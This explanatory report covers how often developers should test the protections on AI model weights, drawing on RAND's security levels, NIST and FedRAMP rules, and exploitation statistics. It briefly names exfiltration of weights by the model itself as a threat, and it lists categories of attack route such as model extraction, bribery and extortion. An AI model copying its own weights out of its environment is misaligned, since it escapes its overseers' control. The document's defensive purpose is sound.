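# Minimum security testing schedules and records for protecting AI model weights

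## Model weights, attackers and the kinds of security test

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts until the model does its task well. Anyone who has the weights, the model's architecture (the plan of its layers and connections) and enough computing power can run the model. Companies that keep their most capable models closed therefore protect the weights against exfiltration, which is unauthorised copying or moving of the weights out of their protected environment, whether by a person or by the model itself. They also test these protections. A testing cadence is the schedule for the tests. It sets the longest permitted interval between tests and the triggers, which are events, such as a new model or a changed access system, that require a test even if the interval has not ended. Test records document the methods, findings and repairs.

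*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, describes the threat, drawing on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It focuses on weights partly for economic reasons. Training a leading model takes computing power, data and years of accumulated technique, at a reported cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids all of this and can run the stolen model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, at a cost that RAND estimated at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). The thief also needs the model's architecture, but this is a small amount of information that many employees know and an expert might infer from the weights.

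Model weights are seldom stored in only one place. RAND lists five environments that need protection: the cluster that trains the model, the research systems on which staff fine-tune and study it, the servers for the company's internal use, the servers for public use, and machines on the premises of another organisation that runs the model independently. Weights may also remain in backups, checkpoints (snapshots left over from training) and copies that researchers meant to delete. The security team may not know that these copies exist. RAND's examples come from outside AI. Uber kept backups of user databases in a less secure environment, where attackers found them, and an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs had personal records of 17.5 million people on a laptop that thieves stole. Testing the main store does not show whether copies elsewhere are secure, so testers need an accurate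 list of copies to set the scope of any test.

Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. The owner also cannot cancel the stolen copy like a password, because it works on any suitable machine the thief controls. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) describes the same property in openly released models, where running a model on one's own hardware can keep data private but also makes misuse harder for others to monitor. One of its examples is Mixtral 8x7b, which Mistral AI released through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Stolen weights could spread the same way. RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports on a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Fixing a weakness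 after a theft protects only future models, so owners need to find weaknesses before attackers use them.

### Who might steal weights, and how

RAND identifies 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct routes by which an attacker could get closer to the weights. Fifteen involve ordinary computer intrusion, by running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, or undermining or bypassing the access control system. Five are specific to AI systems, including model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs weights from a model's answers. Seven need physical access and range from planting a doctored device to military takeover. Five target people, for example through bribery or extortion. The other six involve suppliers, eavesdropping and leaked signals, or malware that crosses into isolated networks. RAND included a route if it found evidence of successful use, if most of the experts who commented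 thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that never became public.

Not every attacker can use every route to the weights. RAND sorts attackers into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attackers each level should stop.

| Attacker | People and time | Budget for the operation | Level that should stop it |
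|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer means but sensitive access | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, with state resources | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
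| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The definitions contain hedges that later users of the levels can easily drop. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attacker, or most of that attacker's operations, while an SL5 system only "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations. RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a later essay by RAND's lead author, Nevo, likewise says that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the most capable states.

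RAND asked its experts how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company with SL1 defences. An operation counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remained. For the route through additional, less secure copies, the estimated chance of success is 20 to 40 per cent for amateurs and more than 80 per cent for both kinds of state operation. For bribery, it is less than 20 per cent for the two weakest attackers and 60 to 80 per cent for OC3, the group that includes insiders. RAND then assigned countermeasures to security levels. It started from the weakest attacker with more than a 20 per cent chance on the relevant route and adjusted the result in further rounds with the experts.

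These figures are expert judgements. RAND describes them as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. The estimates describe 2024. Nevo expects AI models to strengthen attackers with modest resources, and if that happens, a $10,000 operation will be more dangerous than the one RAND's experts considered.

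Eight of the 38 routes are probably closed to OC1, OC2 and OC3 but open to states, which may be the most useful result for a tester. A company that tests only against criminals and its own staff could pass every test without examining those eight routes.

### What each kind of test can show

A *vulnerability scan* is an automated search of systems for known flaws and unsafe settings. It checks a list of machines against a catalogue of flaws and produces a list of matches, usually ranked by severity. Because it is automated, a company can repeat it daily at little cost. The scan covers only the listed machines and catalogued flaws, so it will miss a zero-day, which is a flaw that the software's maker and the wider security community have not yet found or dealt with, and a forgotten checkpoint on a server that nobody added to the list.

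In a *penetration test*, skilled people try to find and exploit weaknesses with the owner's permission. They receive a defined set of systems, a period of time and sometimes user accounts or source code. They report each successful break-in with the steps needed to reproduce it. Testers often break in by combining several small weaknesses that a scan would have listed separately or missed. A clean result means only that these testers found no way in within that time and scope. It does not show whether the defenders would have noticed a real intruder, because they often know that the test is under way.

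A *red-team exercise* tests detection and response through an authorised simulation of a particular attacker pursuing a goal. The organisers set the attacker's means, starting point (an employee's account, say) and goal, such as reaching the system that holds the weights, and they tell as few defenders as possible about the exercise. The exercise produces a timeline of the attackers' moves alongside what the defenders saw and did. A red team needs only one route to its goal, so it may leave most of the system untested. The results also cannot show how the system would fare against attackers more capable than the team. Some attacks on RAND's list, such as extorting an engineer by threatening a relative, would be illegal even in an exercise, and Nevo argues that commercial testers cannot reproduce the techniques of state-sponsored operations.

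In a *tabletop exercise*, the people responsible for security, legal matters and management discuss an invented incident while a facilitator gives them new facts. The discussion produces a list of gaps in the response plan, such as nobody knowing who can order the public servers turned off or whom to call at night. Because it touches no live system, it cannot show whether the servers would turn off when someone gave the order. RAND's benchmarks include response protocols, funding and qualified staff on call at all hours from SL2 upwards, but no tabletop exercise at any level.

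An *audit* compares an organisation with a written standard. The auditor collects policies, logs and system settings, interviews staff, and reports whether the evidence shows that each requirement is met. Of the five kinds of test, only an audit produces a statement that outsiders can compare across companies. However, a control that exists and operates as described can still fail against an attack that the standard's writers did not foresee. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171, the US rules for contractors who handle sensitive but unclassified government information. Its SL4 benchmark includes controls equal to FedRAMP High, a US government baseline for cloud services. RAND does not ask for an audit or certification against either standard.

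In practice, these kinds of test are less distinct than their definitions suggest. RAND groups red-teaming and penetration testing under one heading. A buyer who wants to know what a "red team" did has to ask which attacker the team simulated, what access it started with and whether the defenders knew about the test.

### RAND's testing ladder

Appendix B of *Securing AI Model Weights* describes a benchmark system for each security level (SL), and each includes testing. The levels are cumulative, so an organisation at SL4 also does everything listed for SL1 to SL3.

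| Level | Testing that the level adds | Timing that RAND gives |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | The internal security team looks for flaws and vulnerabilities | At least once a year |
| SL2 | An accredited outside organisation reviews and penetration tests the system; rewards for outsiders who report flaws; mock phishing of employees | Outside test before the system counts as secure; no interval for repeating it |
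| SL3 | Penetration testing by the security team, with special attention to the interface to the weights; penetration tests of buildings and physical access; an elite, well-funded outside red team with access to design, code and employee credentials | "Continuously" for the security team's own tests; none for the outside red team |
| SL4 | Research and red-teaming on ways to attack the weight interface; physical red-teaming of the place that holds the weights; an outside team with a record of dealing with foreign intelligence services; automated and manual attempts to get data out of the weight environment | "Ongoing" for work on the interface, continual for the automated attempts; none for the rest |
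| SL5 | A dedicated team searches for zero-days and other unknown flaws that might affect the system | None, though the team is a standing one |

The tests go deeper at each security level. At SL2, an accredited firm can test the system much as it would test any other company's. At SL3, the outside team starts with information that a real attacker would have to steal. It reads the design documents and code, holds employee credentials so it can simulate an insider attack, and can request any further access it needs to test other parts of the system. The team gets this access because a defender at SL3 must assume that an attacker has unexpected access. The attacker may be an employee, have a zero-day exploit, or have studied the system for longer than its builders did.

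From SL3 upwards, RAND wants independent security layers, each of which should hold even if all the others fail completely. It wants reviewers to test each layer separately and to treat the failure of one as a failure of the whole system. The benchmark has two such layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so a full review at SL5 would contain at least eight separate tests. Most of these would start by giving the testers everything that the other layers protect.

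RAND's security levels specify almost no test frequencies. Only the internal review at SL1 has a fixed interval, once a year. The outside test at SL2 is due before anyone calls the system secure, but RAND does not say how long that judgment remains valid. The terms "ongoing" and "continuously" set no maximum gap between two tests of the same component. RAND is more specific about other measures. It sets deadlines for installing software updates, suggests hourly sweeps of the premises for intruders and monthly sweeps for unauthorised devices at SL3, and asks for extensive screening every six months of employees with access to the weights. It gives no comparable figure for how often the elite outside red team should return. Nevo later proposed a different kind of exercise, in which US intelligence and military agencies would attack strategically important AI systems every quarter in "live-fire"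 conditions. The essay gives no reason for choosing that interval.

The purpose of RAND's security levels helps explain the gaps. RAND calls its benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and offers them to help companies and governments judge roughly which measures go with which degree of protection. The measures at each level are an estimated minimum, which a security team should adapt to its own systems. The SL3 benchmark includes continuous penetration testing, but the benchmark is binding only if a law, a contract or a company's own policy adopts it.

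RAND urges all frontier model developers, whatever their security level, to use outside red-teaming that reasonably simulates the relevant attackers. This is one of its eight urgent priorities, most of which RAND thought feasible within about a year if developers prioritized them. In 2024, it found that frontier developers had not yet implemented the eight comprehensively.

RAND extended the framework in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which applies the same five attacker categories to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI systems. These insights leak more easily than weights because people can pass them on in conversation. The paper renames the 2024 levels weight security levels, WSL1 to WSL5, to distinguish them from a parallel scale for insights, so SL3 and WSL3 mean the same thing. It presents its framework as descriptive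 and leaves each organisation to decide what level of protection each asset deserves. A company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

### Where the experts agreed and where they split

The benchmarks for the lower security levels are better supported than those for the higher ones. RAND reports significant agreement among its experts on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2, which consist mostly of established good practice and include the yearly internal review and the accredited outside penetration test. The experts differed over the details of SL3. Some wanted the level slightly higher or lower, and others wanted to add or remove a few measures.

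Experts disagreed about the whole idea of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would already hold against every attacker, including the most capable states. Others claimed that no system could significantly hinder a state's top-priority operation. If the first group is right, testing whether data can be smuggled out of the weight environment and permanently hunting for zero-days are expensive and add little. If the second group is right, the same tests may still expose particular flaws, but passing them would be almost no evidence of safety from such a state. RAND chose benchmarks between these positions through consultation and compromise, with no experiment that could have settled the disagreement.

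The experts broadly agreed about digital intrusion and about what weaker attackers can do. They disagreed more about physical access, suppliers, human intelligence and signal leakage, especially when the attackers were states rather than criminals. On the AI-specific routes of attack, they mainly agreed that nobody knows how feasible these are. They generally accepted insider threats as a significant risk, even though these span many of the categories. That agreement lends some support to giving the SL3 red team employee credentials, despite the expense.

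The dispute was also about money and convenience. The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that would slow down research or change a company's culture. Fourteen of the 32 interviewees were senior staff at frontier AI companies, which would bear the expense and disruption and know the most about both. RAND does not report which groups held which positions, so we can't tell whether these staff held different views from the other interviewees.

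Experts disagree about how many people should have authorised access to the weights, which directly affects how tests should be designed. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls drastically, for instance to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND's SL3 benchmark falls in between and sets a different limit for each kind of access. It allows 100 people to run their own code on the weights with limits on the output, 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 to copy them. Each group is a different kind of insider for a red team to impersonate. A test that starts from an ordinary employee's account covers none of them unless the team gains the same access.

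RAND leans towards caution about the strongest attackers. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so an estimate based on detected operations would be too low. The usual method of pricing an attack also underestimates these attackers, because a state that has already paid for its tools and access can reuse them for far less than they cost to develop.

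## How to set the interval between tests

RAND's benchmarks specify many tests but few intervals, so a developer that adopts them must still decide when to run each test. It can test on a fixed schedule, after trigger events, or continuously. Outsiders can easily check whether a company kept to a fixed schedule, and scheduled tests can find weaknesses that nobody had reason to suspect. But a company that tests every January and replaces its access system in February will run the new system untested for eleven months. If the replacement triggered a test, the company would test the new system within days. Trigger-based testing fails when nobody notices or reports the event, such as a researcher copying a checkpoint to a server missing from the company's inventory.

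Even with continuous testing, some time passes between checks of each component, so the interval still has to be set. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-7* reproduces an explanatory note on monitoring from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In that note, "continuous" means often enough to support decisions about risk, and the right frequency may differ from one control to another. A company could therefore check a slow-changing control twice a year and still call its monitoring continuous.

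FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), rules for companies that sell cloud services to US agencies, combines all three approaches. Providers must look for vulnerabilities "persistently" and should automatically test a sample of any new or significantly changed systems. It also recommends calendar limits. In the strictest of four classes, a provider should test samples of similar machines every day, systems whose settings are likely to drift every 7 days, and everything else every month. In the least strict class, the limits are 14 days, three months and six months. None of these limits was written with model weights in mind. FedRAMP will apply the rules from 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027.

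### Why someone has to justify the number

NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, requires penetration testing at an "organization-defined frequency" (current text, reproduced in FedRAMP's *Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring*). Organisations also set the frequency of their control assessments and, under the continuous monitoring control, set separate frequencies for monitoring, assessing and reporting. They choose how often to run routine vulnerability scans, but must also scan when someone reports a new vulnerability that might affect the system (FedRAMP's *Risk Assessment*). On the wording alone, a company could comply by setting a five-year interval for penetration tests and keeping to it.

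The blanks in SP 800-53 fit NIST's general approach. Under NIST's 2011 guide, *Information Security Continuous Monitoring for Federal Information Systems and Organizations*, system owners set the frequency of assessments based on the organisation's tolerance for risk and the system's design and surroundings. When it announced the guide, NIST (2011) listed the criteria for choosing how often to check each control among the guide's major features, and expected the answers to differ between controls. A policy that says "quarterly" therefore can't justify that interval by citing SP 800-53. Someone inside the organisation chose it and should be able to give reasons. The guide also calls for written conditions that trigger a review of the monitoring strategy itself, so a company that settled on yearly tests in 2024 should have recorded then what would make it reconsider.

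### How long a weakness stays open

One way to justify a number is to estimate how long a weakness would stay open under each schedule. Let T be the interval between tests, p the chance that one test finds a given weakness, and R the time that repair takes after discovery. A weakness that appears at a random moment waits T/2 on average for the next test. If that test misses it, it waits a further T for each new attempt. The average number of misses before a discovery is 1/p − 1, so the search takes T/2 + T(1/p − 1), which simplifies to T(1/p − 1/2). Adding the repair gives the mean exposure time:

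**D = T(1/p − 1/2) + R**

If serious weaknesses appear at a rate of λ a year, the average number open at any moment is λD, with D in years. The chance that at least one is open is roughly 1 − e^(−λD).

Suppose two serious weaknesses appear each year, a test finds each one with probability p = 0.5, and repair takes 30 days.

| Schedule | Mean exposure time | Average number open | Chance that at least one is open |
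|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 578 days | 3.2 | 96% |
| Quarterly | 167 days | 0.9 | 60% |
| Monthly | 76 days | 0.4 | 34% |
| Weekly | 41 days | 0.2 | 20% |
| Weekly, repair in 15 days | 26 days | 0.1 | 13% |

These inputs are illustrative and don't describe a real developer, but the pattern carries over to other inputs. With yearly tests, nearly all the exposure comes from the time taken to find weaknesses, so the interval matters far more than the speed of repair. With weekly tests, repair accounts for 30 of the 41 days of exposure. If repair still took 30 days, even a test that found every weakness immediately would leave a 15 per cent chance that one was open, which is worse than weekly tests with repair in 15 days. A company that already tests weekly therefore gains more from faster repair than from more testing.

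To steal the weights, an attacker also has to find an open weakness, and where the system has independent layers, as RAND recommends from SL3 upwards, the attacker needs a way through each of them. If the figures in the table applied separately to each of two layers, both would be open at once about 92 per cent of the time with yearly tests, 36 per cent with quarterly tests and 4 per cent with weekly tests. Extra layers therefore add little protection if the company seldom tests them. In practice, the layers share staff and suppliers, so their failures will coincide more often than this.

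The calculation assumes that weaknesses arrive at random, that p is the same for every weakness, and that each test is independent of the one before, although none of these assumptions is quite true.

Many weaknesses arrive with a change, such as a new model or access system, which is a reason to test after each change as well as on a schedule. If each test has probability p of finding a given weakness, testing immediately after the change that introduced it multiplies the mean time to find it by 1 − p. With yearly tests and p = 0.5, the mean falls from 548 days to 274. The extra test does not help with flaws that outsiders discover in software that has not changed.

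Differences in p between weaknesses distort the estimate more. Suppose half of the weaknesses are easy to find (p = 0.9) and half are hard (p = 0.1). The average is still 0.5, but the mean search time rises from 1.5 intervals to about 5. Repeated tests by the same team with the same tools have a similar effect, because the team will probably miss the same weaknesses again. The table is therefore optimistic for any company that never changes its testers or methods.

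Some weaknesses will never be found by a given test, however often it is run (p = 0). A vulnerability scan, for example, will never discover that a research account has more access to the weights than it should. Suppose that one of the two weaknesses that appear each year can be found only by a penetration test. Weekly scans alone would leave it open indefinitely, and another would be added every year, so a company that reports only its scanning frequency discloses very little about its exposure. If we again take p = 0.5 for each test on the weaknesses it can find, the chance that something is open is 82 per cent with weekly scans and a yearly penetration test, and 43 per cent with weekly scans and a quarterly one.

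### How soon attackers use a known flaw

The formula treats every day a flaw stays open as equally dangerous. For widely used software, records of real attacks show how many days defenders tend to have after a flaw becomes public before attackers exploit it.

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports 495 flaws for which the security company VulnCheck first found evidence of attacks in the first half of 2026. The median time from a flaw's entry appearing in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, to its first known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) breaks down the 495 flaws.

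| Time from CVE publication to evidence of exploitation | Share of the 495 flaws |
|---|---|
| On the day of publication or earlier | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days | 32% |
| More than a year | 30% |

Because scans miss uncatalogued flaws, scanning more often would not have helped with the 23 per cent. Only other defences would have helped, such as further layers or a red-team exercise that assumes the attacker has a zero-day. The choice between weekly and monthly scans matters mainly for the 15 per cent. For more than 60 per cent, the first evidence of an attack came over a month after publication, so a monthly scan with prompt repair could often have fixed the flaw in time. Yearly tests look too infrequent because, even if they miss nothing, the average wait for the next one is six months, well over the 80-day median.

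Whether attackers are getting faster depends on the measure. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the share of flaws that attackers used by the day of publication rose from 23.6 per cent in 2024 to about 29 per cent in 2025, then fell to 23 per cent in the first half of 2026. Attackers used about 200 flaws within 31 days in that half-year, against comparable figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025, although the number of published flaws had grown by 45 per cent in six months. These counts may rise, because evidence of an attack often surfaces long afterwards.

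Other companies report a sharper change. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which draws on investigations by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, estimates that the mean time to exploit in 2025 was minus seven days, meaning that attacks began on average a week before a patch existed. Google's figure was 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* reports that the median time until a flaw enters the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities fell from 8.5 days to 5. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) claims that AI has shrunk the time to exploit known flaws "from months to mere hours", but the announcement gives no figures for that change.

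The figures of minus seven days, 5 days and 80 days measure different things. Mandiant counts from the patch, and VulnCheck counts from the CVE entry. A minority of flaws that attackers used for months before anyone fixed them can pull a mean below zero. The government list is also much narrower than VulnCheck's. VulnCheck saw attackers try 61 exploited flaws on its decoy machines, and only 12 of those were on the government list. The breakdown is more useful for setting a scanning schedule than any of the averages, because it shows how many flaws a given interval could catch.

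These figures also cover only attacks that exploit software vulnerabilities. Such attacks began 31 per cent of breaches in Verizon's data and 32 per cent of intrusions in Mandiant's, but only 7 per cent in Rapid7's, where accounts without a second login factor led with 44 per cent. Attacks that rely on a bribed engineer or a stolen password have no publication date to count from. A third of VulnCheck's flaws were in website-building software, which has little to do with weight storage. Its list does include 28 flaws in AI products, among them MLflow, which teams use to track experiments and models, and Ray, which spreads computing work over many machines. The data are directly useful for deciding how often to scan such systems, but almost no use for deciding how often a red team should return.

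### Attackers' tools improve between tests

A defence can weaken without changing if attackers gain better tools, and AI models are the most obvious source of these. A flaw that took too much work to exploit last year can then become a serious weakness this year, with no event inside the company to signal the change.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of the cyber tasks that leading models can complete alone, based on the time a human expert would need. The tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in self-contained systems. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the task length at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, 2026). Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. At the newer rate, task length grows about 1.6-fold over a quarter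 and 5.9-fold over a year, compared with 2.8-fold over a year at the older rate.

By this measure, a yearly red-team exercise can be badly out of date before the next one. If the team used the best models available, attackers with equivalent access a year later could automate tasks nearly six times as long. A quarterly exercise would lag much less. This growth gives little reason to run scans more often, since it is about 3 per cent a week.

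Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded the trend, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a faster trend. They also came close to the limit of what the test can measure. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five every time, despite a token cap that AISI set low to keep results comparable. In separate trials on simulated company networks, a later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second attack, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. An earlier version had done worse, so a company that re-tests only when a developer announces a new model could miss a jump in capability.

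However, task length does not measure whether an attack would succeed. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model started with access that a real attacker would have to gain. AISI states that its evidence does not show how these abilities carry over to defended, real-world systems. Experts timed only some of the tasks and estimated the length of the rest.

Evidence from actual attacks shows a smaller effect from AI so far. Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year breaches became the direct result of AI, and Kutscher attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and systemic failures. Garrity traced 1,061 published flaws that researchers had found with AI help and could confirm attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, about the same rate as for all flaws. He concludes that claims about AI-assisted discovery go beyond the evidence. But his sample consists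 of flaws that defenders found and published, so it would not show what attackers do with AI in private, and Mandiant's cases all date from before the models that broke AISI's trend. A developer that waits for clear evidence of AI-driven theft would be waiting for a theft it can't undo. AISI's results are a reason to shorten the interval between skilled tests, but they do not establish how long it should be.

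### What frequent testing costs

Frequent tests can become shallow. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8* includes a NIST note that penetration testers work within limits of time, resources and skill. A company that doubles the number of tests may halve the days for each. Under the formula, quarterly tests beat a yearly test with p = 0.5 only if each has at least a 15 per cent chance of finding a given weakness.

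Suppose a team spends 40 days on its yearly test and each day has the same chance of success. Four 10-day tests would then have p = 0.16 each, and the mean search time would fall from 548 days to 528, which is hardly worth the trouble. If the 40-day test was already thorough, with p = 0.9, its last weeks added little, and splitting it cuts the mean search time from 223 days to 163. If some weaknesses take three weeks of work to find, 10-day tests will never find them. Shorter intervals help mostly because they add testing. Repeating an automated scan costs almost nothing, but skilled attackers are expensive, so the objection is sound for penetration tests and red-team exercises on a fixed budget.

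The larger burden of frequent testing may fall on the engineers who have to repair what the tests find. CIS's *Security Stagflation* cites Verizon's finding that the median organisation faced roughly 50 per cent more critical vulnerabilities than the year before, while the mean time to resolve them fully rose from 32 days to 43. With 43 days for repair, the weekly schedule in the example leaves a 25 per cent chance of an open weakness instead of 20. Moving from monthly to weekly tests finds a weakness about 35 days sooner on average, but if the extra findings delay repair by more than 35 days, the company ends up more exposed than before. Moving from yearly to quarterly tests finds a weakness about 411 days sooner, and no plausible repair backlog would cancel that gain. NIST adds that a plan for acting on the data matters at least as much as collecting it. Repair deadlines therefore belong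 in the same policy as the test dates.

Sampling reduces the amount of testing needed. FedRAMP lets providers test a sample of effectively identical machines, unless that makes detection less effective. NIST warns that a sample may miss variation in the whole population, and for weights the unusual machines are the main concern. A few tests can cover a thousand identical servers, but they won't cover a research machine that holds an old checkpoint.

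Testers' access is also a risk, because an attacker who compromises a tester gains that access. NIST's scanning controls provide for privileged access, and RAND's SL3 red team has code and credentials. Garrity lists Trivy, a vulnerability scanner, among the products whose flaws attackers exploited in early 2026. Kutscher describes attackers who broke into software suppliers, stole long-lived access keys and used them to enter customers' systems.

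The risk that testing itself leads to a compromise grows with the number of tests. If each test had a one in a thousand chance of leading to a compromise, four tests a year would carry a risk of 0.4 per cent and 52 tests a risk of 5 per cent. This favours giving the most frequent tests the least access. A daily scanner can often use an account that reads settings but cannot open the weight files, while a team that needs an engineer's credentials can test less often and under closer supervision. FedRAMP also says that providers should not weaken a system's security to make it easier to test. If a company opens a firewall for a quarterly test and forgets to close it, the firewall could stay open until a later test catches the mistake.

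## Automated scanning and deadlines for fixing what it finds

Standards give more exact intervals for automated scans than for any other security test. These standards were written to protect payment card and US government data, so a developer that uses their intervals for model weights is inferring that they are suitable there too. The developer also has to decide how quickly to fix what the scans find.

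### One scan cycle, step by step

Each cycle starts with an inventory of machines. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's guidance on *BOD 23-01*, a binding operational directive for federal agencies, describes two ways to find them. A tool can try to contact every address in a range, which works only on smaller networks with the older type of internet address. It can also listen to network traffic and note machines it has not seen before. The team also needs an inventory of copies of the weights. At SL2, RAND wants the company either to prevent copies that break its storage rules or to search the network for them regularly.

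The scanner then examines each machine. In an authenticated scan, it logs in with an account that can read the installed software and settings. Without a login, it detects only what the machine exposes over the network, so it may miss an outdated library inside an inference server. CISA warns that attackers commonly target scanning accounts.

Next, the scanner compares what it found with a catalogue of known flaws. If the catalogue is a month old, even a daily scan will miss flaws published since then. CISA's directive therefore requires agencies to update the catalogue within 24 hours of the vendor releasing a new version, according to Forrester's *CISA Releases Directives On Asset Discovery And Vulnerability Enumeration*.

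Some matches are false alarms. A supplier may have fixed the flaw in an old version without changing the version number that the scanner reads, or the flawed component may be installed but switched off. An analyst checks the doubtful matches and dismisses the false alarms. Dismissing a real flaw by mistake can do more harm than a false alarm, because it may suppress the same warning in every later scan.

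The team ranks the remaining flaws, often with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10, and repairs them in that order. FedRAMP distinguishes remediation from mitigation. Remediation eliminates a flaw, for example by installing a corrected version of the software. Mitigation reduces the risk while the flaw remains, for example by blocking the network port attackers would use to reach it.

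Finally, a rescan checks that the fix worked, since an update may have failed on a few machines, or a server may still be running the old code because nobody restarted it. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, requires rescans to confirm that the organisation has resolved all high-risk and critical flaws (Cloudaware's *11.3.1 Internal vulnerability scans are performed* reproduces the text).

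### What the scan has to cover

RAND's SL2 benchmark treats three things as sensitive: direct access to the weights, code that can access them, and any code or configuration that affects the system's security. At a typical AI company, that definition covers much more than the storage servers.

| Component | How a flaw there could expose the weights |
|---|---|
| Weight storage and backups | An intruder could read the files |
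| Key management | An intruder could obtain the keys that decrypt the files |
| Cluster schedulers, which assign jobs to machines | An intruder could start a job on a machine that loads the weights |
| Inference servers | They hold usable weights in memory while answering requests from outside |
| Code with read access, such as fine-tuning and debugging tools | An intruder could turn permitted reading into copying |
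| Build pipelines, which turn source code into running software | Altered code could reach every server as an approved update |
| Firmware, the built-in software of hardware components | Malicious code could survive a reinstallation of the operating system |
| Drivers for accelerators, the chips that run the model | An intruder could gain control of the machine while the weights are in use |

Several of these components have a poor security record. RAND cites a 2024 report of attacks on AI workloads through Ray, and firmware flaws that endangered millions of data-centre servers. It expects popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict security review because they depend on so many other packages. RAND also wants hardware code audited at SL4, and describes graphics processors and network cards as a "particularly large gap" in that auditing. A scanner can still compare a driver's version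 with the supplier's published flaws, but a clean result means less where few people have looked for flaws.

A developer can't copy the scope of BOD 23-01, a government directive, unchanged, because it excludes systems that may hold weights. It doesn't cover containers (the short-lived software packages in which many AI jobs run) or services that another company manages. It also excludes networks with a true physical air gap, although CISA notes that people often apply the term to networks that are only logically isolated. Developers can scan the image from which a container starts, since a fortnightly scan will probably miss a container that runs for ten minutes. On an isolated network, someone has to carry in the updated catalogue under the same controls as any other data.

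### How often to scan

The scanning rules differ in how much they call for and whether it is mandatory. PCI DSS binds organisations through the card industry, BOD 23-01 binds US federal civilian agencies, and FedRAMP's rules bind cloud providers that want its certification. FedRAMP is replacing its monthly scans with the Consolidated Rules for 2026, which sort providers into classes from A (least strict) to D (strictest). FedRAMP has two certification routes, the established Rev5 and the newer 20x.

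| Text and version | What to check | Longest interval | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | Internal systems and internet-facing addresses | 3 months | Required |
| FedRAMP Rev5, outgoing process | The cloud service's systems | 1 month | Current process for most Rev5 services |
| FedRAMP Consolidated Rules for 2026 | Samples of similar machines | A: 14 days; B: 7 days; C: 3 days; D: 1 day | Recommended |
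| Same | Systems likely to drift from their settings | A: 3 months; B: 1 month; C: 14 days; D: 7 days | Recommended |
| Same | All other systems | A and B: 6 months; C and D: 1 month | Recommended |
| Same | Whether machines work as intended and documented | 20x: B 7 days, C 3 days; Rev5: C and D 1 month | Required |
| CISA BOD 23-01 (2022) | Which machines are on the network | 7 days | Required |
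| Same | Flaws on every machine found | 14 days between scan starts | Required |

PCI DSS has the longest required interval, and the PCI Security Standards Council's *For vulnerability scans, what is meant by "quarterly"* gives 90 days as the maximum gap. Organisations must complete their scans and any required repairs within each three-month period, so a flaw published just after a passing scan could stay open for about 90 days without breaking the rule. The Council's *Vulnerability Management for PCI DSS* strongly encourages more frequent external scans. The standard is stricter about scan quality. Since 31 March 2025, it has required internal scans to use privileged logins and organisations to document any system that cannot accept one, as HALOCK's *Preparing for PCI DSS 4.0.1* explains.

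Industrial Cyber's *CISA directive mandates asset discovery, vulnerability enumeration on FCEB agencies* reports that CISA requires agencies to search for machines every week and start a vulnerability scan every 14 days. Agencies must start each new scan even if the last one is unfinished, because a large network can take more than 14 days to scan. A machine that every scan fails to reach could go unchecked for months even though the agency starts each scan on time. A developer can close this gap by tracking the number of days since each machine's last successful authenticated scan and reporting the largest value.

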